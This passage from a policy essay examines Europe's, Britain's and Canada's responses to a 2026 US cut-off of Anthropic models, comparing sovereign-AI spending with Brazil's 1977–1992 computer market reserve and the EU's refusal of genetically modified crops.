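Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, called for cooperation on frontier AI and described Europe as an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*). Neither official threatened to retaliate or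 to shut out American products.

Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

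Britain had reason to expect better treatment because its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had examined both models before release. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that London spent the weekend asking for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. Miller's *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy* (2026) reports that the British government denied that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had sought one. Britain got no exemption. The New Statesman (2026) noted that some people who had opposed leaving the EU were privately glad to be outside it, because Britain could make its own deals with Washington on computing and models. The order did little to support that argument, since it treated Britain like everyone else.

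Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the restrictions showed why the country needed greater "sovereign AI capability", according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed Britain's own regulators for putting safety ahead of competitive AI, Nolan reports. Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". It fits this case badly because American export controls, not British safety rules, caused the loss.

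Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded more calmly, saying, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He thought nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify. Canada sends more than 70 per cent of its exports to the United States, and Carney treated AI as part of the same dependence.

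### How much money followed

Governments quoted large sums for sovereign AI in 2026, but many of the plans predated the shutdown. The Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. Canada launched its strategy, AI for All, on 4 June, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026). The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* puts the strategy at $2.3 billion, only part of which is for sovereign computing. Canada had already published a digital sovereignty framework in November 2025, as Global Government Forum's *Governments of UK and Canada announce plans to secure AI sovereignty* notes.

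On 16 June, four days after the order, a British minister in the House of Lords cited £1.6 billion in existing programmes for sovereign AI, with £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

The EU and its members later announced several projects. On 30 July, the EU called for bids for up to seven very large data centres (Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). The Commission had announced the idea in early 2025. In September, 19 EU countries launched a joint project for industrial AI (Krempl (2026), in *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*). European countries have also agreed to set up the European Future AI Lab to work on frontier models (Telecompaper, in *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). The Commission is also preparing a Sovereign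 Tech Equity Fund. Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, doubts the fund because he finds that the EU tends to deliver when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, but to miss its targets when it relies on private investors.

| European plan | Headline sum | State of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Technological Sovereignty Package | €422 billion over ten years | Investment target, financing not confirmed |
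| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | €50 billion | In preparation, depends on private investors |
| AI gigafactories | €30 billion | About €1 billion committed |
| Joint industrial AI project | Over €10 billion | Announced by 19 countries |
| European Future AI Lab | Over €1 billion | Initial public and private funding, work to start in spring 2027 |

Adding up the column could count some money twice, because the first plan is a target for total investment that may include some of the others. The money committed to the gigafactories was about 3 per cent of the headline figure.

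The political effort continued after access returned. At a meeting in Paris in December 2026, eight large European companies, including Airbus, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, promised joint AI projects, and 80 companies presented about 30 more projects worth over €3 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen pointed to both American and Chinese restrictions on technology over the past year. The loss of access in June probably strengthened the case for spending, but no one has shown how much of the money depended on it.

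Few of these plans keep foreign AI out. Nolan reports that under the Commission's proposal, about 10 per cent of public cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, and the other 90 per cent would stay open to all suppliers. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure. Germany, France and the Netherlands have gone further on their own by moving some public services off Microsoft's systems, and the European Parliament has replaced Google's search engine with a French one.

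### Does independence add competitors?

A country that builds its own AI to avoid dependence may end up joining the AI race. So far Europe has hardly done so. In June, Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said that Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, had "fallen far behind" over the previous two years, according to The Decoder. Most of the projects announced in Paris are for uses such as car design and aircraft, which need good models but not the most advanced ones.

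A few programmes do aim at the frontier. SPRIND, a German government agency for radical innovation, is running a €125 million contest that gives ten teams computing power and support for two years from July 2026. In autumn 2028, up to three winners should be ready to raise €1 billion each. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) describes an EU competition, opened in February 2026, to fund one project to train a frontier model. A project called EUROPA is to build an openly available model in all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* (2026).

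Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years. He gave the figure in an interview with the podcast host Tom Reed, recorded a week after the shutdown. The European Future AI Lab and the German contest together have about €1.1 billion (some $1.3 billion), roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of his estimate. Leicht also expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, it would have risen by around $450 billion by the time the German winners start seeking their €1 billion.

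At this scale, the search for independence adds developers but probably no serious competitors to the leaders. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race becomes more dangerous when the leader's margin narrows, and a project that everyone knows is well behind does not narrow it. A successful $500 billion project might come close to the leader and so narrow the margin. The danger would then depend largely on how badly its members wanted to prevent an American victory. Allies who trusted Washington would have little reason to cut safety to overtake it, but an episode like the one in June reduces that trust.

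Europe's spending may also strengthen the American companies that Europe wants to depend on less. Stan reports that the gigafactories will run on American chips. If half of the €30 billion were spent on chips, Nvidia and its American competitors would gain about $17 billion in sales.

### Adopt, bargain or build

Four months before the shutdown, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argued that middle powers should compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies, where they could keep up or even lead. This strategy avoids the huge cost of training models, but it depends on the models remaining available, and a country that has adopted AI widely has more to lose if they are cut off. Geiping argued in June that a cut-off during a diplomatic quarrel could do serious economic damage, because AI is part of the economy in a way that nuclear weapons never were.

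The risk of a short cut-off is a poor reason not to adopt AI. Suppose a country loses all its AI for 19 days a year and benefits from it on the other 346. The cut-off would cancel the year's gain only if the loss on each day without AI were about 18 times the gain on a normal day. That is possible for a hospital or a power grid with no backup, but unlikely for a whole economy. The risk becomes a stronger reason not to adopt if a cut-off could last for months, or if the supplier could threaten one to demand concessions on trade or defence.

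Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute argues that Europe cannot build models to compete with Mythos or Fable, and should respond to that threat by securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats, according to The Decoder. A contract with Anthropic would not have been enough in June, because the company was obeying a US government order. A data centre in Europe would not have been enough either, since the order covered foreigners wherever they were. Europe would need a promise of access from Washington, and something to bargain with that Washington did not want to lose.

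Leicht's preferred strategy is for middle powers to make themselves necessary to the American AI industry by controlling bottlenecks, such as specialised parts and advanced manufacturing. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Countries could also host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. The United States would then hurt itself by cutting them off. He admits that the United States would still have more leverage than these countries, and a reason to bring the same industries home.

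Leicht's fallback is a joint frontier model. Its possible members are Europe, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which together produce somewhat over $30 trillion a year. The project would cost $125 billion a year, or about 0.4 per cent of their output. Chips and software would be harder to secure than money. Leicht estimates that the project would need around 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which Washington could refuse to license. It would probably also need American coding agents, AI systems that write software, at least until it had built its own. Washington withdrew Fable for fear of misuse, so it is unlikely to help others build an equivalent that it could not control. It might also retaliate in other areas, for instance by sharing less intelligence with Europe. Leicht expects that the project will probably not happen, though he considers a frontier model of one's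 own the only complete protection.

Others want Europe to be independent without racing to build the best models. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin thinks Europe must develop and run capable models itself, because American ones can become unavailable at any time. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wants several European suppliers, since companies may stop publishing open-weight models. Sandra Wachter of Oxford told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller models that need less computing power and electricity. She doubts that closing the gap with the best American models is worth the cost if they are only a few percentage points better.

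Smaller European models would be a sensible backup. They could keep essential services running during a cut-off, although they would not match Fable. An open-weight model already on a European server cannot be switched off from abroad. These models would be least useful for defending against cyberattacks, because an attacker with a better model may find a flaw first.

### All the risk and none of the benefit?

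Leicht told Reed that countries without frontier models will by default "capture all the risk" from AI and get very little of the benefit. The point about risk is easier to defend. A criminal can use a model against a German hospital whether or not Germany has its own model. Germany also had no say in June over which safeguards were good enough, because Anthropic and the American government decided that between themselves. Between 26 June and 1 July, some American organisations could use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems while European ones could not. But the countries that build AI face most of the same dangers, including accidents in their own laboratories.

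The second half is too strong for a country that can buy AI. If a firm pays €100 a month for a tool that saves it €500 of work, the developer abroad gets €100 and the firm keeps €400. The buying country misses out on the developer's profit, the tax on that profit and control over the product. In the study by Bonabi and colleagues, Italian programmers completed less work when they lost ChatGPT in 2023, so an imported model must have been helping them.

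Leicht's argument depends more on later effects. He accepts that a lead of a few months in research matters little today, because a new product may take 24 months to reach customers. But if automated factories shortened that to six months, a three-month lead would be half a product cycle instead of an eighth. The leading country could also register patents first and use what it learned from each product to improve the next. Whether this happens depends on how fast factories, clinical trials and regulators can move, and so far they are much slower than software.

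He also thinks protecting existing jobs would make things worse, because firms that cannot reorganise around AI would lose customers to firms that can. In his illustration, a country that held unemployment at 5 per cent for a year or two might then see it jump to 15 per cent. China's recent job protections are based on the opposite view, that slower change gives workers time to learn new skills.

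A country that closed its market to American models would come closest to the outcome Leicht fears. It would give up the €400 in the example, while attackers abroad would keep their tools. Leicht counts such closures among the ways middle powers could make their own position worse, since they would also lose the chance to become a partner that the United States needs. A refusal limited to a few uses, like the AI Act's ban on reading employees' emotions, avoids these losses because the country can still buy AI for other uses.

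## Brazil's closed computer market in the 1970s and 1980s

Brazil built its own small computers and kept foreign ones out from the late 1970s until the early 1990s. Like today's middle powers, it was a customer of the industry, not a leader. Europe is trying something similar but less restrictive by building AI that it hopes will make it less dependent on the United States. That work has barely begun, and such plans take years to succeed or fail. Brazil's market stayed closed long enough for economists to measure how far Brazilian machines lagged behind, and for the United States to threaten Brazil's exports.

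### A market reserved for Brazilian firms

Brazil's military government had several reasons to want its own computers. Imported machines added to a trade deficit. The armed forces disliked relying on foreign electronics, and in 1971 the navy ordered a Brazilian-designed computer from the University of São Paulo. Many engineers wanted to design computers instead of selling and repairing foreign ones.

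*Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (Luzio and Greenstein, 1993) dates the policy to 1977 and describes its aim as technological autonomy. The government let foreign companies such as IBM make mainframes, the large machines that served whole organisations, but barred them from microcomputers, the desktop machines just coming onto the market.

Vianna (2019) describes how, between 1978 and 1980, Brazil's intelligence service pushed aside the nationalist engineers who had been running the policy and put a new body, the Special Secretariat for Informatics, in charge. In 1984 Congress passed an informatics law that, according to Seward, gave the "market reserve" a solid legal basis for eight years. By then the reserve had spread to printers, disk drives, factory automation, chips and software.

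The secretariat could refuse a foreign product if a Brazilian company made something "functionally equivalent". The best-known case concerned MS-DOS, the Microsoft program that ran most of the world's personal computers. The Brazilian firm Scopus had a similar program called SISNE. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will Keep Computer Import Limits--Brazil*, SISNE resembled MS-DOS 3.0, which Microsoft had already replaced with versions 3.2 and 3.3. No Brazilian program matched those, but the secretariat apparently wanted to protect future versions of SISNE.

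The rules also raised costs for the companies they protected. Brazilian computer makers had to buy parts such as transistors and picture tubes from Brazilian suppliers, who charged two to five times the world price.

### Three to five years behind

It is hard to compare computer prices across countries, because the machines differ and keep improving. Luzio and Greenstein dealt with this by collecting the prices of 513 Brazilian models from lists that a São Paulo newspaper printed between October 1984 and July 1992. They then used hedonic regression, a method that estimates how much each feature of a product adds to its price:

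ln(price) = constant + quarter effect + age effect + sum of (value of each feature × amount of it).

The features included memory, disk space and processor type. A machine with a 16-bit processor, for instance, cost about 28 per cent more than an otherwise similar 8-bit one. The quarter effect measures how the price of a machine with fixed features changed over time. Using American estimates of the same kind, Luzio and Greenstein calculated that a typical Brazilian computer in 1984 would have cost 53 per cent as much in the United States as it did in Brazil.

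The study also measured how many years earlier American computer buyers had been getting the same value for money. Brazilians in 1985 got the value that Americans had got in mid-1981, and by 1990 the lag was more than five years. The published version of the study, Luzio and Greenstein (1995), puts the usual lag at three to five years.

Brazilian computers improved quickly during the 1980s. Adjusted for inflation and quality, their prices in local currency fell about 6.6 per cent a quarter between 1984 and 1990. Brazil stayed behind because it had started behind and its prices fell no faster than American ones. A country that shuts out the leader's products can therefore make rapid progress for years without catching up.

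To estimate what this cost buyers, the working paper multiplies spending, S, by the share of the price that buyers would have saved at American prices, k, and adds an allowance for the extra computers they would have bought:

loss = k × S × (1 + 1.5k/2).

The figure of 1.5 is an American estimate of how strongly demand responds to price. In 1984 Brazilians spent $126.5 million on legal microcomputers. With k at 0.466, an open market would have saved them about $59 million on those machines and given them another $21 million in benefits from buying more. The closed market therefore cost them about $80 million.

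The loss by this method was $716 million from 1984 to 1988, a third of total spending. The published article lowers the share to nearly 20 per cent, or somewhat under $440 million if the spending figures did not change. Some of that money went to Brazilian manufacturers, so it was not a loss to Brazil as a whole. But the estimate leaves out the harm to companies that needed good computers for their own work.

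### Brazilian firms and their smuggling rivals

The reserve created a Brazilian computer industry, which produced 614 microcomputers in 1980 and about 183,000 in 1986. Beck's *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, a London School of Economics thesis, credits the reserve with drawing Brazilian banks and industrial groups into computing, building local technical skill and limiting the influence of multinationals for more than a decade. Mexico, which had a less ambitious policy, persuaded foreign companies to take minority stakes in joint ventures.

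Autonomy was harder to achieve. Every microcomputer in Luzio and Greenstein's data was a copy of a foreign design, usually American. Brazilian engineers learned a lot by taking these machines apart and rebuilding them, but still depended on other countries for new designs and chips. Brazilian firms sold almost nothing abroad. *The effect of industrial policies on the electronic sector in Brazil* (Batista, 2010) judges the country's electronics policy by its exports and cites it as a good example of Brazil's "dreadful" reputation for promoting chosen industries.

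High prices also made smuggling profitable. Inspectors could easily raid large companies and government offices, so these had to buy Brazilian machines. Individuals and small businesses mostly bought smuggled ones, although they then had to rely on illegal repair shops. Luzio and Greenstein cite one estimate that smugglers had 65 per cent of the personal computer market by 1991.

Seward writes that companies doing serious research, which the policy was supposed to encourage, often lost out to competitors that smuggled in parts or copied foreign technology. Colonel Edison Dytz, one of the architects of the 1984 law, became a harsh critic of the policy in 1987, after he had left the secretariat and started a computer consulting firm.

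The reserve also hurt exporters in other industries. Carmakers and others needed computer-controlled machine tools to keep up with foreign competitors, and the reserve made these tools expensive and hard to get. A government that keeps AI out to protect one group of workers could similarly harm jobs in industries that need AI to compete.

### The American trade case

On 7 September 1985, Brazil's independence day, the United States announced an investigation of the informatics law under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 lets the American government impose tariffs or other restrictions in response to foreign practices it considers unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. The Reagan administration opened the case without waiting for a company to complain, according to a 1986 memo released by the CIA. Brazil objected at once in a note that the General Agreement on Tariffs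 and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), circulated as *United States Investigation of Brazilian Informatics Law and Practices* (1985).

Brazil made concessions one at a time. In December 1986 President Reagan suspended part of the case because Brazil had narrowed its import restrictions, according to a memorandum in the American Presidency Project archive. He suspended a second part in June 1987, after Brazil's lower house voted to protect software copyright (Fitzwater, 1987).

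Then Brazil refused to license MS-DOS. In November 1987, Reagan announced tariffs to offset $105 million in lost American sales, along with a ban on Brazilian computer products (Reagan Library, 1987). He argued that the refusal set a precedent that effectively closed Brazil's software market to American companies. But Brazil passed a new software law, and in 1988 the United States postponed the sanctions. The US trade representative, Clayton Yeutter, said, "we want to give Brazil the benefit of the doubt" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Postpones Curbs on Trade With Brazil*).

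American pressure changed the software rules, but the hardware reserve outlasted that pressure, and Brazilian politics probably did more to end it. By the end of the 1980s the reserve had little popular support. Fernando Collor, who became president in 1990, had promised to dismantle it by the end of 1992, about when the law was due to expire anyway. Buyers put off purchases while waiting for imports. Brazilian firms cut prices and dropped their least efficient models, and the lag shrank to about four years. Many engineers lost their jobs, and many of those who stayed sold computers for joint ventures with multinationals, which was the kind of work the policy was meant to free them from.

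### Why shoemakers faced the threat

The planned ban on Brazilian computers would have done Brazil little harm, since it exported hardly any. If a country buys a technology but does not sell it, the supplier's government has to tax the country's other exports to put real pressure on it. SUNS (1986), a news service on trade and developing countries, reported that July that the United States was threatening action against Brazilian shoes and clothing.

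Retaliation is politically effective because it gives industries outside the protected one a reason to lobby against the policy. Brazil's shoemakers gained nothing from the market reserve that benefited its computer makers. They might have ignored it if retaliation had not put their American sales at risk. The more a country sells to the home market of the supplier it has shut out, the more industries have a reason to press its government to drop the policy.

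World trade rules gave Brazil limited protection against American retaliation. Under GATT, a country could retaliate only after a panel had examined the dispute and the other members had agreed. SUNS argued that the American plan would break the rules even if the complaint against Brazil was justified. But Brazil had already begun to make concessions, and a ruling years later would do little for exporters who lost orders in the meantime.

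### The same law in 2025 and 2026

Section 301 has become more important since February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs, including a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods. Brazil is again a leading target. In June 2026 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR 2026) ruled against Brazilian practices in six areas, including deforestation and ethanol. The digital complaints were about court orders that made American social media companies remove political content and "policies that favor its national champion" in electronic payments.

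That champion is Pix, an instant payment system that Brazil's central bank both runs and regulates. Banks must display it at least as prominently as competing services, according to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026). The Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, thinks this may be the first Section 301 case to treat a country's own payment system as a trade offence.

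The Pix complaint could matter for sovereign AI. Brazil built a public payment system and gave it advantages, but it has not banned foreign payment companies. A government that built its own chatbot and required public offices to use it could face a similar complaint, even if it blocked no American models.

A 25 per cent US tariff on many Brazilian goods took effect on 22 July 2026, with exemptions for coffee, beef and some orange products (Xinhua, 2026). Two days later, the United States added 12.5 per cent in a separate case about forced labour. *Brazil Awaits US Tariff Offer After Lula Win* reports that by October, duties of 25 or 37.5 per cent covered $10.8 billion of Brazil's exports (Silva, 2026). If trade continued unchanged, the 25 per cent tariff alone would cost Brazilian exporters and their American customers a combined $2.7 billion a year. Only part of this cost is due to Brazil's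 digital rules, since the United States also imposed the tariff in response to the other five practices.

In November the United States proposed another 10 per cent on aircraft and higher duties on sugar. The Rio Times' *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar* (2026) gives the sugar duty as 44 to 60 cents per kilogram on imports above a quota. Raw sugar traded at about 40 cents per kilogram in early December, so the duty would be higher than the world price. The public can comment until 30 December.

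Brazil's government says that Washington is trying to interfere with Pix and that Brazil will not yield (Brandão, 2026, *Brasil critica possível novo tarifaço dos Estados Unidos*). In its formal reply to USTR in July, it had argued that the Americans simply disagreed with its "sovereign choices" and had not shown any harm to US commerce (Brazilian government, 2026). It has also turned to the WTO over the forced-labour tariff.

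The United States has made similar threats against richer countries. On 23 July 2026 the European Union fined Google €890 million for breaking the Digital Markets Act. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the fine put the EU-US trade deal in doubt (Euronews, 2026). The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, 2026). In June he had threatened a 100 per cent tariff on French wine over France's 3 per cent tax on the revenue of large digital companies.

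Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant quoted by 冯 (2026) in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, expects such tariffs to fall mostly on exporters with little connection to technology, just as Brazil's shoemakers had nothing to do with computers. Retaliation can also target technology companies directly. *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* (Accounting Today) reports that USTR raised the possibility of fees or restrictions on foreign services and named the French AI developer Mistral among the European companies with access to the American market.

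None of these disputes is about a ban on AI, but a government that shut out American models to protect its own developers would restrict American companies more directly than Brazil does with Pix, so it should expect at least as much pressure.

### Refusing as a customer

Brazil's closed market had little effect on the leaders of the computer industry. SUNS reported that the Brazilian market grew from $200 million in 1978 to $2.3 billion, while the American share of sales fell from 95 to 50 per cent. American sales therefore rose about sixfold, from $190 million to roughly $1.15 billion, while Brazil was closing much of the market. They might have risen faster without the market reserve. The American Commerce Department put the lost sales at about $400 million a year, but that was less than 1 per cent of IBM's revenue. A middle power that shuts out foreign AI to become independent is unlikely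 to slow the AI race either.

The capability gap was much larger than the effect on American companies, and it would matter more in AI. A country three years behind at the end of 2026 would be using models from late 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. A lag that long is less likely now, because the best open-weight models are only some months behind the frontier. If a government let its companies build on these models, it could keep foreign services out while doing less harm to itself than Brazil did. But its developers would still rely on foreign companies to keep publishing new models, much as Brazil's computer makers relied on American designs.

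When China turns away American chips, it has advantages that Brazil lacked, including a huge home market and AI developers close to the frontier. A smaller country is more likely to succeed if it protects only what it can make well, sets a date for reopening the market and exports to many countries. Brazil set a date, but it protected so many products that its computer makers suffered from their suppliers' weaknesses.

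## Europe's refusal of genetically modified crops

Brazil's closed computer market had little effect on what other countries bought or built. Europe's refusal of genetically modified (GM) crops affected other countries much more, because Europe imports a lot of food and farmers who wanted to sell there had to consider its rules. GM crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory, usually so that the plants survive a weedkiller or produce their own insecticide. American farmers began growing them widely in 1996. The EU approved a few, then stopped approving new ones in October 1998.

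### A halt that no law declared

In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals of GM products until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing them. No law suspended the approval procedure, but applications stopped moving through it. Approvals resumed in 2004, once the new rules were in place.

Some governments also banned products that the EU had approved. Global Farmer Network, a farm advocacy group, counts nine such bans by Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg on crops such as maize and oilseed rape.

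Since 2015, EU law has let member states forbid the growing of a GM crop without having to show that it is dangerous. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, reports that by 2020 MON810, the only variety authorised for growing, was banned in all or part of 19 member states. MON810 is a maize that kills the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels through the stalks. The bans cover only growing, so a country that forbids its farmers to plant MON810 can still import GM maize and soy.

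### What the WTO condemned

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt and the national bans at the WTO in 2003. The EU denied that any moratorium existed, but in September 2006 a panel found that one had been in place at least from June 1999 to August 2003.

USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* summarises the findings. The moratorium and the handling of 24 of the 27 individual products in the complaint had caused "undue delay", which breaks the WTO's agreement on health and safety measures. All the national bans at issue also broke the agreement, because the governments had not based them on proper risk assessments. The EU's own scientific committees had already judged the products acceptable, which made the bans hard to defend.

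*The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, an analysis from the American Society of International Law, notes that the panel did not decide whether GM crops are safe or whether the EU's approval procedure was lawful. The panel also declined to rule on whether the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may act before the science is settled, is a general principle of international law. A country could therefore still require approval for each GM product, as long as it decided within a reasonable time.

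Howse and Horn point out in *European Communities* that the panel held that a measure without enough scientific support might be lawful if it also served aims other than health and the environment and complied with other WTO agreements. This matters beyond farming. A government that kept out a technology to protect jobs would not need to prove a health risk, but it would still have to follow the ordinary rules against discriminating between trading partners or favouring domestic goods.

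The ruling changed little in practice. The United States asked in January 2008 for permission to retaliate, then agreed to suspend the request, so the EU avoided the kind of sanctions that had threatened Brazil's shoemakers. The EU authorised 34 GM products between the panel's creation and December 2010, according to WTO (2010), but the United States complained that it had approved none since August. Most of the national bans on growing GM crops came after the EU lost the case.

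### Seventy thousand hectares and a great deal of soy

The Americas grow GM crops on a far larger scale than Europe. In 2024 the United States grew 75.4 million hectares, Brazil 67.9 million and Argentina 23.8 million (Seed World's *Adoption Record*, 2025). These three countries and Canada together had 85.2 per cent of the world total, according to Inf'OGM, a French group critical of the technology. The world total reached a record 216 million hectares in 2025 (AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*).

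*Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025), written for the US Department of Agriculture, estimates that Spain planted almost 70,000 hectares of GM crops in 2025. That was about 95 per cent of the EU's GM area, and Portugal had the rest. The four American countries therefore grow GM crops on roughly 2,400 times as much land as the EU.

European pigs, chickens and cattle still routinely eat GM soy. The EU approved imports of the main GM soybean in 1996, before the halt, and imports have continued since. ISAAA puts imports of soy products at more than 30 million tonnes a year around 2020. In the 2025/26 season the EU imported 14 million tonnes of soybeans (Williams' *EU Soybean Imports Seen at 13.7M Tons in 2026/27*). It also took over half of the 23.3 million tonnes of soybean meal that Brazil exported in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Brazil soybean meal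 exports reach record in 2025 amid growing EU demand* (2026). Not all of this soy is genetically modified, but Guerrero puts demand for non-GM meal at barely 2 per cent of sales in Spain, the EU's largest importer of feed ingredients.

By a rough calculation, growing this soy takes about 9.5 million hectares, slightly more than the area of Portugal and nearly 130 times the land on which the EU grows GM crops itself. Half of Brazil's meal exports is about 11.7 million tonnes, and a tonne of soybeans yields about 0.8 tonnes of meal, so the meal requires some 14.6 million tonnes of beans. Adding the 14 million tonnes of whole beans gives 28.6 million tonnes, which is divided by a yield of 3 tonnes per hectare. The estimate includes all the land for these beans, even though other buyers use some of their oil, but it also leaves out meal from Argentina.

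Europe imports GM soy mainly because much of the continent is poorly suited to growing soy, and it was buying soy from the Americas long before anybody modified the crop. The refusal mainly affected maize, and French farmers who could not plant GM maize planted ordinary maize instead. Little production had to move abroad, so the leakage rate for growing GM crops was probably low. But the refusal did not reduce Europe's use of GM soy, and it left any environmental harm from growing that soy, such as heavy use of weedkiller, in South America.

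Labelling rules explain why Europeans accept GM soy in animal feed but rarely find it in their food. Food with GM ingredients must carry a label, and Guerrero reports that most manufacturers removed the ingredients to avoid labelling. Meat, milk and eggs from animals given GM feed need no label. Shoppers who would reject food labelled GM therefore buy pork from pigs raised on GM soy without knowing it.

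Depending on imports also limited what the EU could refuse later. ISAAA's *EU Faces Possible Collapse in GM Soy Imports in 2009/2010* (2007) describes an internal European Commission study of what would happen if American, Argentine and Brazilian farmers switched to a new GM soybean before the EU approved it. In the study's worst case, Europe would be 32 million tonnes short and could make up only about a fifth of that by growing more itself. The EU approved the new bean in December 2008.

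Maize was easier to replace, so the approval delays could shift that trade to other suppliers. American maize exports to Spain fell sharply from 1998, when American farmers were planting varieties that the EU had not approved. Spanish traders turned to other EU countries, Ukraine and Brazil. Guerrero expected American sales to exceed 2 million tonnes in 2024/25, because American maize is cheap and the EU and the United States now approve varieties closer together in time.

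### Zambia's food aid and the fear of losing Europe

In 2002, after drought and poor harvests, well over two million Zambians were short of food. President Levy Mwanawasa refused American maize because some of it was genetically modified. His government feared for people's health, since Zambians eat maize at almost every meal. It also feared that farmers would plant some of the grain and spread modified genes to local maize, and that European buyers would then reject Zambian produce such as baby corn.

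Milling the grain would have dealt with the export problem, because milled grain cannot be planted. Zimbabwe and Mozambique accepted GM maize on the condition that it was milled, but Zambia refused even milled maize for its own people. Fear of losing European customers therefore cannot fully explain Zambia's refusal. The World Food Programme brought in other food, and the next harvest was much better. How many people suffered or died because of the decision remains disputed.

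The export fear seems to have been unjustified for most of Africa. In *Are Genetically Modified (GM) Crops a Commercial Risk for Africal?* (2006), the political scientist Robert Paarlberg found that very little of what African countries sold to Europe came from crops with a GM version. Their main exports there were goods such as coffee, tea, cocoa, flowers and vegetables, which European buyers had no reason to suspect of being genetically modified.

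Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson reached a similar conclusion in *Some Implications of GM Food Technology Policies for Sub-Saharan Africa* (2005), using a model of world trade. They found that Europe's import barriers would only slightly reduce Africa's gains from growing GM crops. If African countries banned GM imports to protect their access to Europe, their consumers would lose far more than their farmers gained. Both studies base their estimates of the risk on trade in the crops themselves. A European supermarket avoiding any "GM country" could still have dropped a supplier of unmodified beans, and a small exporter with one large customer had reason to worry.

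For some exporters outside Africa, the danger of losing export sales was real. Canadian flax growers sold most of their crop to Europe and got a GM variety withdrawn in 2001 to protect those sales. In 2009 European laboratories still found traces of it in Canadian shipments, and the trade collapsed. Monsanto, then the leading GM seed company, shelved a weedkiller-resistant wheat in 2004 after North American farmers warned that buyers in Europe and Japan would reject it. In both cases, farmers in countries that welcomed GM crops gave up a GM variety because foreign customers did not want it.

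Africa's slow adoption of GM crops is weaker evidence of refusal spreading through trade than the wheat and flax cases. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States told the WTO panel that Europe's moratorium had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict trade and research. But the United States was trying to win a case, and African governments had other reasons to hesitate. Many had no system for approving GM crops, and seed companies had developed few varieties for African farmers. Campaigners also warned governments about health risks and dependence on foreign seed companies.

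African adoption is now rising. Ghana began growing a GM cowpea in 2025, and several other countries are introducing GM maize, according to AgriBusiness Global. Inf'OGM calls such cases an "optical illusion" that hides how few countries grow most of the world's GM crops. Even so, Europe's influence over African governments appears to have delayed adoption in some countries but not prevented it.

### Field trials and BASF's departure

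Research left Europe more clearly than any other part of the industry. A developer tests a new crop in open fields before applying to sell it, and must notify the authorities of each trial. *Review of GMOs under Research and Development and in the Pipeline in Europe* (2003), a study for the European Commission by Karine Lheureux and colleagues, found that notifications had fallen by about three quarters since 1998. In its survey, 61 per cent of private companies said they had cancelled GM projects in the previous four years. Companies that disliked the rules may have been more likely to answer the survey, but this would not affect the notification count.

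GM crop trials never recovered to their old level. Guerrero describes the number of trials in Spain, the European country most favorable to the technology, as "very low", and names only three applicants for 2025, testing rice, soybeans and maize. She blames the poor prospect of selling the resulting crops, and expects no new GM plant from Spanish research to reach the market within five years.

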